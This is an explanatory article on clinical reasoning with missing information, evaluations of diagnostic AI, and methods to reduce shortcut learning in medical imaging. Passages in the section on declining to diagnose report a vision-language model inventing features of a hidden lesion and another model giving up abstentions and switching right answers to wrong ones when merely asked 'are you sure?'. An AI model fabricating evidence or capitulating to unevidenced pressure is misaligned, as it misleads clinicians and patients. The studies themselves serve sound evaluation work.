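A study should also report when each input became available and when clinicians first suspected or treated the disease, since the sepsis alerts showed how much the cut-off can matter. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a 2026 review of models that predict heart damage from certain cancer drugs, found that many of the studies it covered did not clearly report when researchers had collected the predictors or assessed the outcomes.

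Finally, a study should report calibration, which tends to deteriorate more than the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. At the start of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no systematic decline, so reporting only the AUC would have hidden the growing overestimate of risk.

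Calibration can also help to identify the cause of a failure if researchers check it separately in patients with and without the cue. For example, the drain detector gives a risk of 80% to patients with a drain and 5% to those without. If pneumothorax became rarer at a new hospital (5% of patients instead of 20%) and nothing else changed, the true risks would be 46% and 1.1%, because the odds would fall by the same factor in both groups. If the new hospital instead put in many extra drains to remove fluid, the true risk might be 46% among patients with a drain but still 5% among those without. This uneven error suggests that the link between drains and pneumothorax has changed and that the model relies on it. Differences in severity between the two groups could produce a similar pattern, so researchers would next erase the drain from some of the X-rays and run the model again.

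## How do clinicians reason when information is missing?

Doctors often diagnose from records as incomplete as the ones models receive. The laboratory may be closed, the old X-rays may be at another hospital, or the patient may be too confused to say when the pain began. Doctors also use many of the signals that raise suspicion when a model relies on them, such as a colleague's decision to order an urgent scan. Whether doctors do this more safely than models depends on how doctors handle missing information.

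### Early hypotheses and targeted questions

In the 1970s, researchers began to observe doctors and medical students thinking aloud while they examined actors playing patients. The doctors thought of a few possible diagnoses early on, before they had collected all the facts, and used them to decide what to ask next. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, describe this method, usually called hypothetico-deductive reasoning, as a guided search in which each hypothesis predicts further findings and the doctor looks for them.

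When a woman has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, her doctor may think of a pneumothorax, a blood clot in the lung and a heart attack. A clot often starts in the leg, so the doctor checks for a swollen calf. A pneumothorax makes breathing sound quieter on one side, so the doctor listens to both sides of the chest. If neither sign is present, the doctor revises the list of possible causes.

Hypotheses also help doctors notice what is missing. A doctor will notice that the calf has not been examined only if they have thought of a clot. If the correct diagnosis is not among the doctor's hypotheses, they may not realise that the test for it is missing. Elstein and Schwarz include this failure among the typical errors in difficult cases.

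The method does not explain why some doctors are better at diagnosis than others. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, students used the same method as experts, but the experts had better hypotheses. Doing well on one case did not predict doing well on the next, which suggests that diagnostic skill depends on knowledge of the particular disease. In familiar cases, experts often recognise the pattern without consciously testing hypotheses, and they probably save the slower method for difficult cases.

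### Pre-test probability and likelihood ratios

The pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has the disease before a test result arrives. A likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change that chance. It compares how often the result occurs in patients with the disease and in patients without it:

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

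A test with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89% has a positive likelihood ratio of about 8 and a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.1. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally common in people with and without the disease, so it does not change the probability that a patient has the disease.

Likelihood ratios apply to odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

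post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

If a patient's pre-test probability is 20%, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 2, a probability of 67%. A negative result with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 lowers them to 0.025, a probability of 2.4%. If nobody did the test, there is no likelihood ratio to multiply by, and the probability stays at 20%.

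Doctors can combine several findings by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the findings are independent of each other both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Fever and sweating usually occur together, so multiplying their ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

Bayes's theorem is the standard rule for updating a probability, but few clinicians calculate with it in daily practice. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a review from January 2026, concludes that clinicians' reasoning can be described in Bayesian terms but that they usually apply the theorem by rule of thumb.

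### When to treat without being sure

A doctor often has to decide on treatment before the diagnosis is certain. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method for calculating how probable a disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't, measured in the same units. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

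p = H / (H + B)

If the harm of treatment (H) is 1 and the benefit (B) is 9, the threshold is a 10% probability of disease. Doctors should treat above it and withhold treatment below it. The more a treatment helps compared with the harm it does, the less certain the doctor needs to be.

The patient in the example should therefore receive treatment after a positive result (67%) but not after a negative one (2.4%). Without a result, the probability is still 20%, so the doctor should treat. A doctor who reads "not done" as "negative" will put the probability at 2.4% and wrongly withhold treatment.

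The table shows what this mistake costs in 1,000 such patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

| Policy | Patients with the disease treated | Patients without it treated | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone and treat those with a positive result | 182 | 88 | 1,550 |
| Treat everyone without testing | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing is the best policy if the test is available. If it isn't, treating everyone achieves about two thirds of the benefit of testing, while assuming that every missing result is negative achieves none.

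In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for deciding whether to test. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. For the test in the example, the thresholds are about 1.4% and 53% if the test is harmless and free. Below 1.4%, even a positive result would leave the probability under 10%, and above 53%, even a negative result would leave it over 10%. If the test is risky, the range in which it is useful is narrower.

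A test can therefore reduce uncertainty without changing what the doctor should do. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, from October 2026, proposes ranking questions and tests by how much uncertainty they remove, using the kind of calculation that G-AUDIT applies to datasets. By that measure, the example test removes more uncertainty at a pre-test probability of 60% (0.51 bits) than at 20% (0.35 bits). But at 60% the doctor should treat whatever the result, so a missing result would not affect the decision.

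### Waiting, trial treatment, safety-netting and old records

When a test isn't available, doctors have several other ways to get information or to limit the harm of a wrong guess.

When information is missing, one option is to wait. Early appendicitis can resemble a stomach infection, but it usually gets worse over the following hours, so a second examination can help tell them apart. Waiting only makes sense if a short delay is unlikely to do serious harm.

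Clinicians can also start a treatment and see whether the patient improves. Improvement is often weak evidence for the diagnosis, because many patients would recover anyway. Suppose 90% of patients with a bacterial infection improve within three days of starting antibiotics, but so do 70% of patients with a viral infection, which antibiotics don't affect. Improvement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 for bacterial infection. A lack of improvement is more informative, with a ratio of 0.33.

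In safety-netting, the doctor sends the patient home with clear instructions about which symptoms to watch for and when to come back. This reduces the harm from a wrong guess without changing the probability of disease. Suppose patients who become worse return promptly and still get 6 of the 9 units of benefit. Treating them immediately then gains only 3 units, and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. A patient with a 20% risk can go home, provided they understand the instructions and are able to return.

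Finally, the missing information may already exist somewhere else. A spot on a lung X-ray is worrying if it is new, but much less so if it looked the same five years ago. Getting the old film may take only a phone call, and it spares the patient another test.

### Where clinicians go wrong

These methods describe good practice, and doctors often fall short of it. In premature closure, a doctor settles on a diagnosis too early and stops looking for alternatives. Elstein and Schwarz describe how clinicians can quickly commit to one hypothesis, forget facts that contradict it and give too little weight to negative findings. Premature closure is particularly harmful when information is missing, because a doctor who has stopped looking won't try to find it.

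Elstein and Schwarz point out that researchers have studied mistakes in clinical reasoning more than successes and have not established how common the mistakes are. They think expert reasoning is very likely to be right in most cases.

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) provides better figures on how clinicians estimate probabilities. It surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, mostly doctors, who read four short cases and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median estimates, with the range supported by published evidence in brackets.

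| Suspected disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

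All twelve estimates were too high. The researchers also calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each practitioner's answers. For urine cultures and negative chest X-rays, the median ratios were about right, so most of the error came from the starting probability. An error in the starting probability matters most when a test is missing, because the practitioner then has nothing else to rely on.

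For mammograms, clinicians' median estimate was 5% both before the test and after a negative result, as if nobody had done the test. This error is the opposite of reading "not done" as "negative".

The estimates were far off, but the treatment decisions may have been better. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. Prescribing would be correct even at the true probability of 10% to 19% if the treatment threshold were 10%, as in the worked example. The benefits and harms of antibiotics may give a different threshold. The survey used written cases, and about half the practitioners were still in training, though the fully trained doctors gave similar estimates.

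Overestimating the likelihood of one disease can also lead doctors to overlook another. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that a false-positive result can cause doctors to accept the wrong diagnosis and miss the true cause of the symptoms.

#### Confidence in hard cases

Doctors ask for another test or a colleague's opinion when they feel unsure, so overconfidence can stop them from looking for missing information. *80% confidence, only 37% success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital, published in *Radiology*, that compared clinicians' confidence with their accuracy. In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians judged whether each of 48 bone X-rays showed a tumour or normal bone. On the hard cases, they were right about 37% of the time, but their confidence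 was about 80%.

The 37% accuracy on the hard X-rays is lower than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so these images must have been misleading. Perhaps some tumours looked like normal bone, or some normal bone looked like a tumour. Because a misleading image looks clear, it may not make a doctor hesitate the way an unclear one might. The 37% covers only the hard cases, so it can't be taken as typical of bone X-rays.

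The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller in dermatology. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, from January 2026, found overconfidence at every career stage, and medical students were the worst at judging their own accuracy. On ten melanoma cases, participants gave the right answer 62.8% of the time, and their average confidence was 69.2%. In 12.1% of these answers, they missed the melanoma and recommended doing nothing, so the patient would have had no further test to correct the mistake.

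### How clinical history affects the reading of images

Radiologists usually receive a short note about the patient's symptoms and the reason for the scan. When the note is missing or incomplete, as is common, they have to interpret the image with less context. Lacson and colleagues (2018) compared 315 scan requests with the doctors' own notes and judged 43% of the requests incomplete or inaccurate in ways that could affect the reading.

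That figure comes from *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020), a review of 20 studies, most of which found that clinical information helped. In an experiment by Song and colleagues (1992), eight readers interpreted 109 X-rays with and without the patient's history, and their average AUC was 0.84 with it and 0.75 without. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) found no significant difference for chest X-rays.

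Aubin and colleagues (2010) showed that what a scan request asks can affect whether readers report a problem. Six readers looked at neck MRI scans that showed a problem in an artery supplying the brain. None of the reports mentioned it when the request described only the patient's symptoms, but all of them did when the request asked a specific clinical question.

A later review by Yapp and colleagues, summarised by Radiology Business, found that knowing the patient's history improved readers' performance on every reported measure in 15 of 22 studies and worsened it in one. But in newer analyses, which also checked whether readers had located the abnormality correctly, readers with a history found more disease (higher sensitivity) but also raised more false alarms (lower specificity).

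#### Better reading or just more information?

A radiologist who knows a patient's history can score higher without reading the image any better, because the history itself predicts the disease. Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues argue in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* that simple comparisons can therefore make history look helpful even when it makes the reading of the image worse. The referring doctor already knows the history and needs to know what the image adds.

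If the radiologist's report already reflects the patient's history, the referring doctor may count the history twice. The same can happen with age when an image model's score already reflects it. Suppose the disease has a probability of 9% (odds of about 0.1), and the likelihood ratios are 3 for the history and 4 for the image. The correct odds are 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 1.2, a probability of 55%. Counting the history twice gives odds of 3.6, a probability of 78%.

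An experiment by Berbaum and colleagues (1994), also in Castillo and colleagues' review, suggests that knowing a patient's history can improve the reading of the image itself. Nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children. Their accuracy score was 0.675 without a history, 0.693 when they received it after viewing the image, and 0.745 when they received it before. The history was probably more useful beforehand because readers then knew where to look. If it had only added information to the final judgement, it should have helped about as much afterwards.

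Clinical information can also mislead radiologists. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) gave four readers ambiguous chest X-rays of children, paired with histories that did or did not suggest bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. On X-rays of children without the disease, readers reported significantly more signs of it when the history suggested it. In a study of CT scans by Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000), the request contained wrong information in five cases, and three of the reports became less accurate after the radiologists read it. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that radiologists, like the vision-language models given misleading case descriptions, can give text more weight than an image.

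### Why a doctor can sometimes discount a cue

When information is missing, clinicians rely on context too, including signals from the care process. A radiologist who receives an urgent request from intensive care expects to find something wrong, and a doctor who sees antibiotics on a drug chart infers that a colleague suspected an infection. Elstein and Schwarz cite evidence that the location of a skin rash strongly affects diagnosis even when it should be irrelevant.

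Doctors' main advantage is that they often know why a cue is there and can ask when they don't. In the earlier lactate example, 10% of patients with sepsis at Hospital A had no test, compared with 90% of the other patients, so a missing test had a likelihood ratio of 0.11, almost as strong as the negative result in this section's example. But if the laboratory is closed at night, the ratio is 1, because nobody gets the test, with or without sepsis. The record looks the same in both situations, so a model that receives only the record cannot adjust for the closure. A doctor who hears about it can stop treating the missing test as reassuring that same night.

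Doctors can also examine the patient again. If someone has no lactate result but is pale, confused and breathing fast, the doctor has direct evidence that the missing result should not be taken as reassuring. Examining the patient can similarly lead a doctor to suspect a pneumothorax without seeing a chest drain.

This explains how doctors can discount a cue, but not how reliably they do it. The studies of misleading histories suggest that doctors often fail to discount false information when they have no reason to doubt it. Doctors also differ in how well they know local practice. A temporary doctor on a first night shift may not know that the laboratory is closed, and could easily assume that a colleague saw no need for the test.

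## Do AI systems notice what is missing and ask for it?

Doctors notice missing information mainly by first thinking of a possible diagnosis. Most tests of diagnostic AI don't require the model to notice missing information, because they give it a written case in which someone has already collected the facts and left out the irrelevant ones.

### Written cases and real encounters

An exam question about a woman with sudden chest pain might mention that her left calf is swollen, so it doesn't test whether a model would think of a blood clot and check for one. The swollen calf is also a hint, because question writers rarely include such a detail without a reason. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) argues that giving a model the complete case can overstate its competence and hide faults such as premature closure and indiscriminate testing.

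*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the hospital records of 2,400 real patients with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. When doctors and models read the same complete records for some of these patients, the doctors got 89% of the diagnoses right and the best model 73%. When the models were given only the history of the illness and could request a physical examination, blood tests and scans, they did worse than with complete records and often failed to request examinations that clinical guidelines call for. They were open models based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

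A newer model, OpenAI's o1, consistently outperformed physicians in a study published in Science, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Early in real emergency visits, when staff still knew little, o1 named the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians, according to a news item reposted by Human Progress. Scarce information therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a language model from diagnosing well, even one as old as o1 now is. But o1 was giving a second opinion on 76 cases that hospital staff had already written up. It didn't have to decide what to ask, and the notes may have conveyed the staff's suspicions as well as the patient's symptoms.

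### Making the model ask

Li and colleagues (2024) built a test called MediQ by breaking medical exam questions into separate facts. One language model plays the patient and has all the facts. A second model starts with little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and decides at each turn whether to ask another question or give its answer.

In MediQ, telling the leading models of the time to ask questions made their answers less accurate. Accuracy improved by more than 20% when the researchers added a step in which the model estimated its confidence and asked another question if that was too low. Even then, the model did worse than one given all the facts at the start. So a model that can diagnose a patient from the full facts can still be bad at collecting them. Nori and colleagues point out that MediQ's cases are only a few sentences long and that the model can question the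 patient but can't order tests.

Their own benchmark, SDBench, is much harder. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated encounters. Each encounter opens with two or three sentences about the patient. A doctor or an AI system can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. A request for "blood work" is too vague. Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct.

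Even these short openings contain selected facts. One describes a man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs, and gives his haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, as 56.9%. He must have had many other blood results, but someone chose this one for the summary, and an experienced reader of such cases will treat it as a clue.

Microsoft published the main results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

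The system's lead over the physicians depends partly on the test conditions: it was 61 percentage points when the physicians had no references, 47 when they did, and 33 on the emergency cases. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The journal cases include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless condition, so the test wouldn't penalise a system for suspecting a rare disease in everyone. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms on these cases.

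### When the original case has no answer

A published case includes only the tests that the patient's doctors ran and the writers chose to report. Physicians and models working through SDBench often requested tests that were not in the case. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but Nori and colleagues found that this reply revealed which requests did not lead towards the diagnosis.

This is informative missingness, but this time the case writers create it. Suppose 90% of published lupus cases include a certain antibody test, compared with 20% of other cases. A reply of "Not Available" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 for lupus, so a model could lower its probability of lupus from 20% to about 3% without learning anything about the patient.

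Nori and colleagues therefore changed the Gatekeeper so that it invents a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and, after discussing them, concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

The change removes a shortcut, but it also means that any test the system requests in specific terms produces a result. SDBench can therefore show whether a system asks for a missing lactate result, but not what it does when the laboratory is closed for the night. A system that treated "not done" as "negative" could get a high score, because it would rarely encounter a test that could not be done.

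Invented results may also be wrong less often than real ones. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it misses one in five patients with the disease. If the Gatekeeper, which is given the diagnosis, always invented the most likely result, the test would be positive in every patient with the disease. A system could then do well by relying on a single test that would miss some patients in practice. The physicians' review looked mainly for leaked information, so it doesn't show whether invented results are wrong as often as real ones. The physicians in the study used the same Gatekeeper, so any such advantage was available to them too.

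### How the system chooses its questions

The version of MAI-DxO in the 2025 preprint makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another chooses the tests that best distinguish between those diagnoses. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

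This is close to the hypothetico-deductive method that clinicians use, with a built-in safeguard against settling on a diagnosis too early. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused too narrowly on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. The five-role panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and got the diagnosis right at an estimated cost of $795.

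The researchers picked that example from cases where the two systems disagreed, and the average difference in accuracy was much smaller. On all 304 cases, o3 scored 78.6% alone, at an average cost of $7,850, and 81.9% with the panel, at $4,735. The saving was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Newer models have since replaced o3, and the results in Science supersede these scores, but the comparison suggests that a strong model could already request enough information on its own, and that the panel mainly helped it request less.

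A model can only ask useful questions about diseases it has identified as possibilities, and it may be weak at identifying them. Rao and colleagues found that language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms (HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises the study). These findings are compatible because the written case has supplied the decisive facts by the time of the final diagnosis, while a doctor needs the list earlier, to decide which facts to look for. The fault that M3 Global Research describes closely resembles premature closure in doctors.

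MAI-DxO does this by instructing an existing model. *DxDirector* instead describes a model trained to start from a patient's vague complaint and direct the whole diagnostic process itself.

### Declining to diagnose

If a system can't obtain the information it needs, it can abstain from giving a diagnosis. Ordinary benchmarks discourage this because a random guess on a five-option question scores 0.2 points on average, while an abstention scores nothing.

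In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid the main skin lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical vision-language model from Google, for a diagnosis. It abstained on only 12% of the images and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, on the other 88%. In one published example, it justified the diagnosis with a description of the hidden lesion's features, similar to the invented descriptions in the Mirage study.

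The researchers then told the model to describe what it could see before deciding. It now abstained on 72% of the images but still diagnosed the other 56. The instruction also improved its accuracy on ordinary images. General hesitancy could explain the increase in abstentions, but it would not explain this improvement.

Basal cell carcinoma seems to have been the model's default answer. The model diagnosed it in nearly all the unmasked images of lupus in one collection. When the researchers used only the part of MedGemma that processes images to match images to disease names, it beat the full model by about 10 percentage points on average. The model therefore encoded more about the skin than it used in its answers, and the describe-first instruction apparently helped it use some of that information. Google has since released a newer version, MedGemma-1.5-4B, so the exact rates are already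 out of date.

#### Abstentions that don't last

*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model sticks to its abstentions. It used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, all supposed to require an image, and replaced each image with a blank white one. The instructions explicitly allowed the model to abstain if it couldn't see or interpret the image.

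In one run, the model noted on 35 of the 60 questions that the image was blank, but it confidently answered 29 of those. It abstained on six questions in that run and four in another. Answering was sometimes reasonable, because the text was usually enough. In earlier tests, the model had chosen the right answer to 38 of the 60 questions every time, with or without the image. Doctors also often act before they are certain, if the likely benefit of treatment outweighs the harm. But a doctor who hasn't seen an ECG would normally ask for it, even if the patient's history already points to a heart attack.

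The researchers then challenged the model's responses over ten turns. In one version, they only asked if it was sure and told it to reconsider carefully. In the other, they claimed that three specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a different answer. The table shows how often the model changed its answer after the first challenge.

| Challenge | Changed with the real image | Changed with the blank image |
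|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three invented specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

The model gave up all of its abstentions when challenged. There were too few of them to compare with its other responses, but the table suggests that they were not unusually easy to overturn, since the model gave up most of its answers too. It was no more likely to keep an answer based on a real image than one based on a blank image, so arguing with the model does not reveal whether it used the image.

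Deferring to three specialists is partly sensible, because real specialists would usually have seen the scan. Changing a diagnosis because someone asks "are you sure?" is much less sensible, because the question contains no evidence. On the 38 questions that didn't need the image, 99 of the 100 answers that had changed by the last turn went from right to wrong. This overstates the problem, because the researchers had selected questions that had been answered correctly, so there were almost no wrong answers to correct.

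Felizzi and colleagues don't name the model, but they had already used it for a study in 2025, so it is at least a year old. A second model, from another company, changed far fewer of its answers to the same 38 questions, only about a third, when told that three specialists disagreed. These results don't show whether the newer commercial models that asked Gurram and colleagues for a better image would keep asking if a user insisted on an answer.

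### Facts that patients do not know to give

In SDBench, the Gatekeeper has the whole case and answers in clinical language, but a real patient may not know which details matter. For example, someone who tells a chatbot they have had a terrible headache since last night may not say how quickly it started unless asked. A doctor would ask, because a headache that becomes severe within a minute can mean bleeding around the brain.

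For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

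When researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

Part of the loss occurred because participants often left important details out of their messages, even though they had the scenario in front of them. Models also sometimes mentioned a relevant condition that the participant then left out of the final answer, so the low score only partly reflects the models' failure to ask. Real patients might do worse than these participants because nobody has written down their symptoms for them, or better because they can feel where it hurts and answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover.

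All three models have since been superseded, and newer ones may ask more and better questions. A high score on complete cases can't show whether they do, since the older models already scored 94.9% on such cases. Testing with simulated patients can only partly replace testing with real people. In the study, language models playing the participants did better than the people did, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would have underestimated the problem.

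### Strategies that the simulations leave out

Systems tested on SDBench can't use clinicians' other strategies, such as waiting, trial treatment and safety-netting. The patient's condition doesn't change while the system works, and every case has to end in a diagnosis. A system therefore gets no credit for recognising that a stomach ache will be easier to diagnose in the evening, or that a patient with a small remaining risk can safely go home.

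Nori and colleagues also list practical limits that their simulation ignores, such as slow results, tests that a hospital doesn't offer, and the discomfort and danger of some procedures. Each test has a price, which discourages the system from ordering everything, but a test's price is a poor guide to how long its result takes. A cheap test that takes three days is of little use to someone who may have sepsis, so a doctor would look for a faster test or start treatment without the result.

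Such problems will arise naturally when the system works with real patients. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The company has not given a start date.

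## Can reliance on artefacts be reduced?

A developer who finds that a model relies on an artefact can change the training data, the training method or the finished model's scores. Each approach has worked in experiments where the researchers knew which artefact to remove. Results are weaker when nobody has identified it, and some methods remove clinical evidence along with the artefact.

### Balancing and cleaning the data

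The simplest remedy is to choose training cases in which the artefact doesn't predict the disease. In the earlier table of 1,000 chest X-rays, 160 of the 200 films with a drain show a pneumothorax and 40 don't. A developer could keep 40 films from each of these two groups, the 40 that show a pneumothorax without a drain, and 40 of the 760 that show neither. A pneumothorax would then be equally common with and without a drain, so detecting drains wouldn't help a model identify the disease. But this would leave only 160 of the 1,000 films for training.

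*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) cites evidence from COVID-19 X-rays that careful data selection can improve results on outside data even when it shrinks the dataset.

Artefacts can be covered or cropped out without discarding any films. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, a free tool developed and tested on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. It paints over text and other annotations, crops the film and flags unusual images for a radiologist to review. In tests, it removed all annotations from 88.5% of films and missed some or all of them on 2.7%. Another 8.9% had none. On about one film in 200, it wrongly painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing.

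To measure the benefit, the team trained networks to distinguish frontal X-rays from side views. A network trained on the original films became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had relied on the text. Networks trained on films without text did well. Because the task was to identify the view and not a disease, the experiment doesn't show how much a diagnostic model would improve.

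AutoQC also found a problem with using the information stored with each image to balance data. The description field gave the view for only 56.5% of the films, and 2.9% of those descriptions would have labelled a side view as frontal.

Removing text from an X-ray leaves other traces of the hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues' network could recognise NIH X-rays from most regions of the image, so a developer can't hide the source hospital by covering the corners.

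Another option is to edit the disease instead of the artefact. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds or removes a chosen finding in a real chest X-ray and leaves most of the image unchanged. Developers could use it to add a pneumothorax to films without drains. However, a model may learn to recognise the editing. MedScope-4B improved greatly on edited images but got no better at distinguishing real frames with polyps from those without.

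### Changing the training

Reweighting achieves the same balance as matching without discarding films. In the drain example, each of the 40 untreated pneumothorax cases would have a weight of 6.25 in training, and each of the 760 healthy films without a drain a weight of about a third. Oversampling has a similar effect by repeating the rare films. Neither method adds patients, so the model still learns from only 40 different untreated cases. Balancing also raises the apparent disease rate from 20% to 50%, so the developer has to recalibrate the model before anyone uses its scores as probabilities.

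Adversarial removal uses a second classifier that tries to identify the artefact from the model's internal representation. Training minimises

error in predicting the disease − λ × error in predicting the artefact

where λ sets how much the second term matters. Because of the minus sign, the main network improves its score by making the artefact harder to identify, while the second classifier keeps trying to identify it.

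A third method splits the representation into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the artefact, and minimises

error in predicting both + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how much the two parts depend on each other. The network may still encode the artefact in z₂, but the diagnosis uses only z₁.

Müller and Berens compared these methods on chest X-rays, eye scans and handwritten digits. The X-ray task was to detect a pleural effusion, with the patient's sex as the unwanted cue. The eye-scan task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the researchers added an artificial noise pattern as the cue. In training, the cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. The table gives results on test images where this link was reversed. It also shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the part of the representation used for diagnosis (50% is chance).

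| Training method | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, eye scans | Sex read correctly, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Oversampling | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial removal | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Splitting (distance correlation) | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Splitting (distance correlation) with oversampling | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Splitting (mutual information) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

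Distance correlation and mutual information are two choices of D. On the X-rays, oversampling alone did almost as well as the best methods and took 2 minutes to train, compared with 52 for splitting with mutual information. Adding distance correlation to oversampling took 3 minutes and helped more on the eye scans, though the simpler methods' results there varied widely between training runs.

The last column is another reason not to confuse encoding with reliance. Oversampling and adversarial removal left the patient's sex about equally easy to read, but the AUC was 0.20 higher with oversampling.

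These methods helped most when the cue and the diagnosis were strongly linked in the training data. On the eye scans, they produced clear gains only when the cue matched the diagnosis in at least 90% of cases, while on the X-rays several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The benchmark also made the task easier for every method, because the researchers knew the cue and had a label for it on every training image.

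### Several cues at once

Hospital data usually contain more than one shortcut. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) extended the mutual information method to separate the disease from several cues at once. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect pleural effusions on X-rays where both sex and age were closely linked to the diagnosis, then reversed both links.

| Training method | Accuracy, links as in training | Accuracy, links reversed |
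|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.6% | 42.6% |
| Earlier version of the method, removing one cue | 87.2% | 51.0% |
| Rebalancing for both cues | 77.7% | 70.3% |
| MIMM-X, removing both cues | 86.3% | 70.4% |

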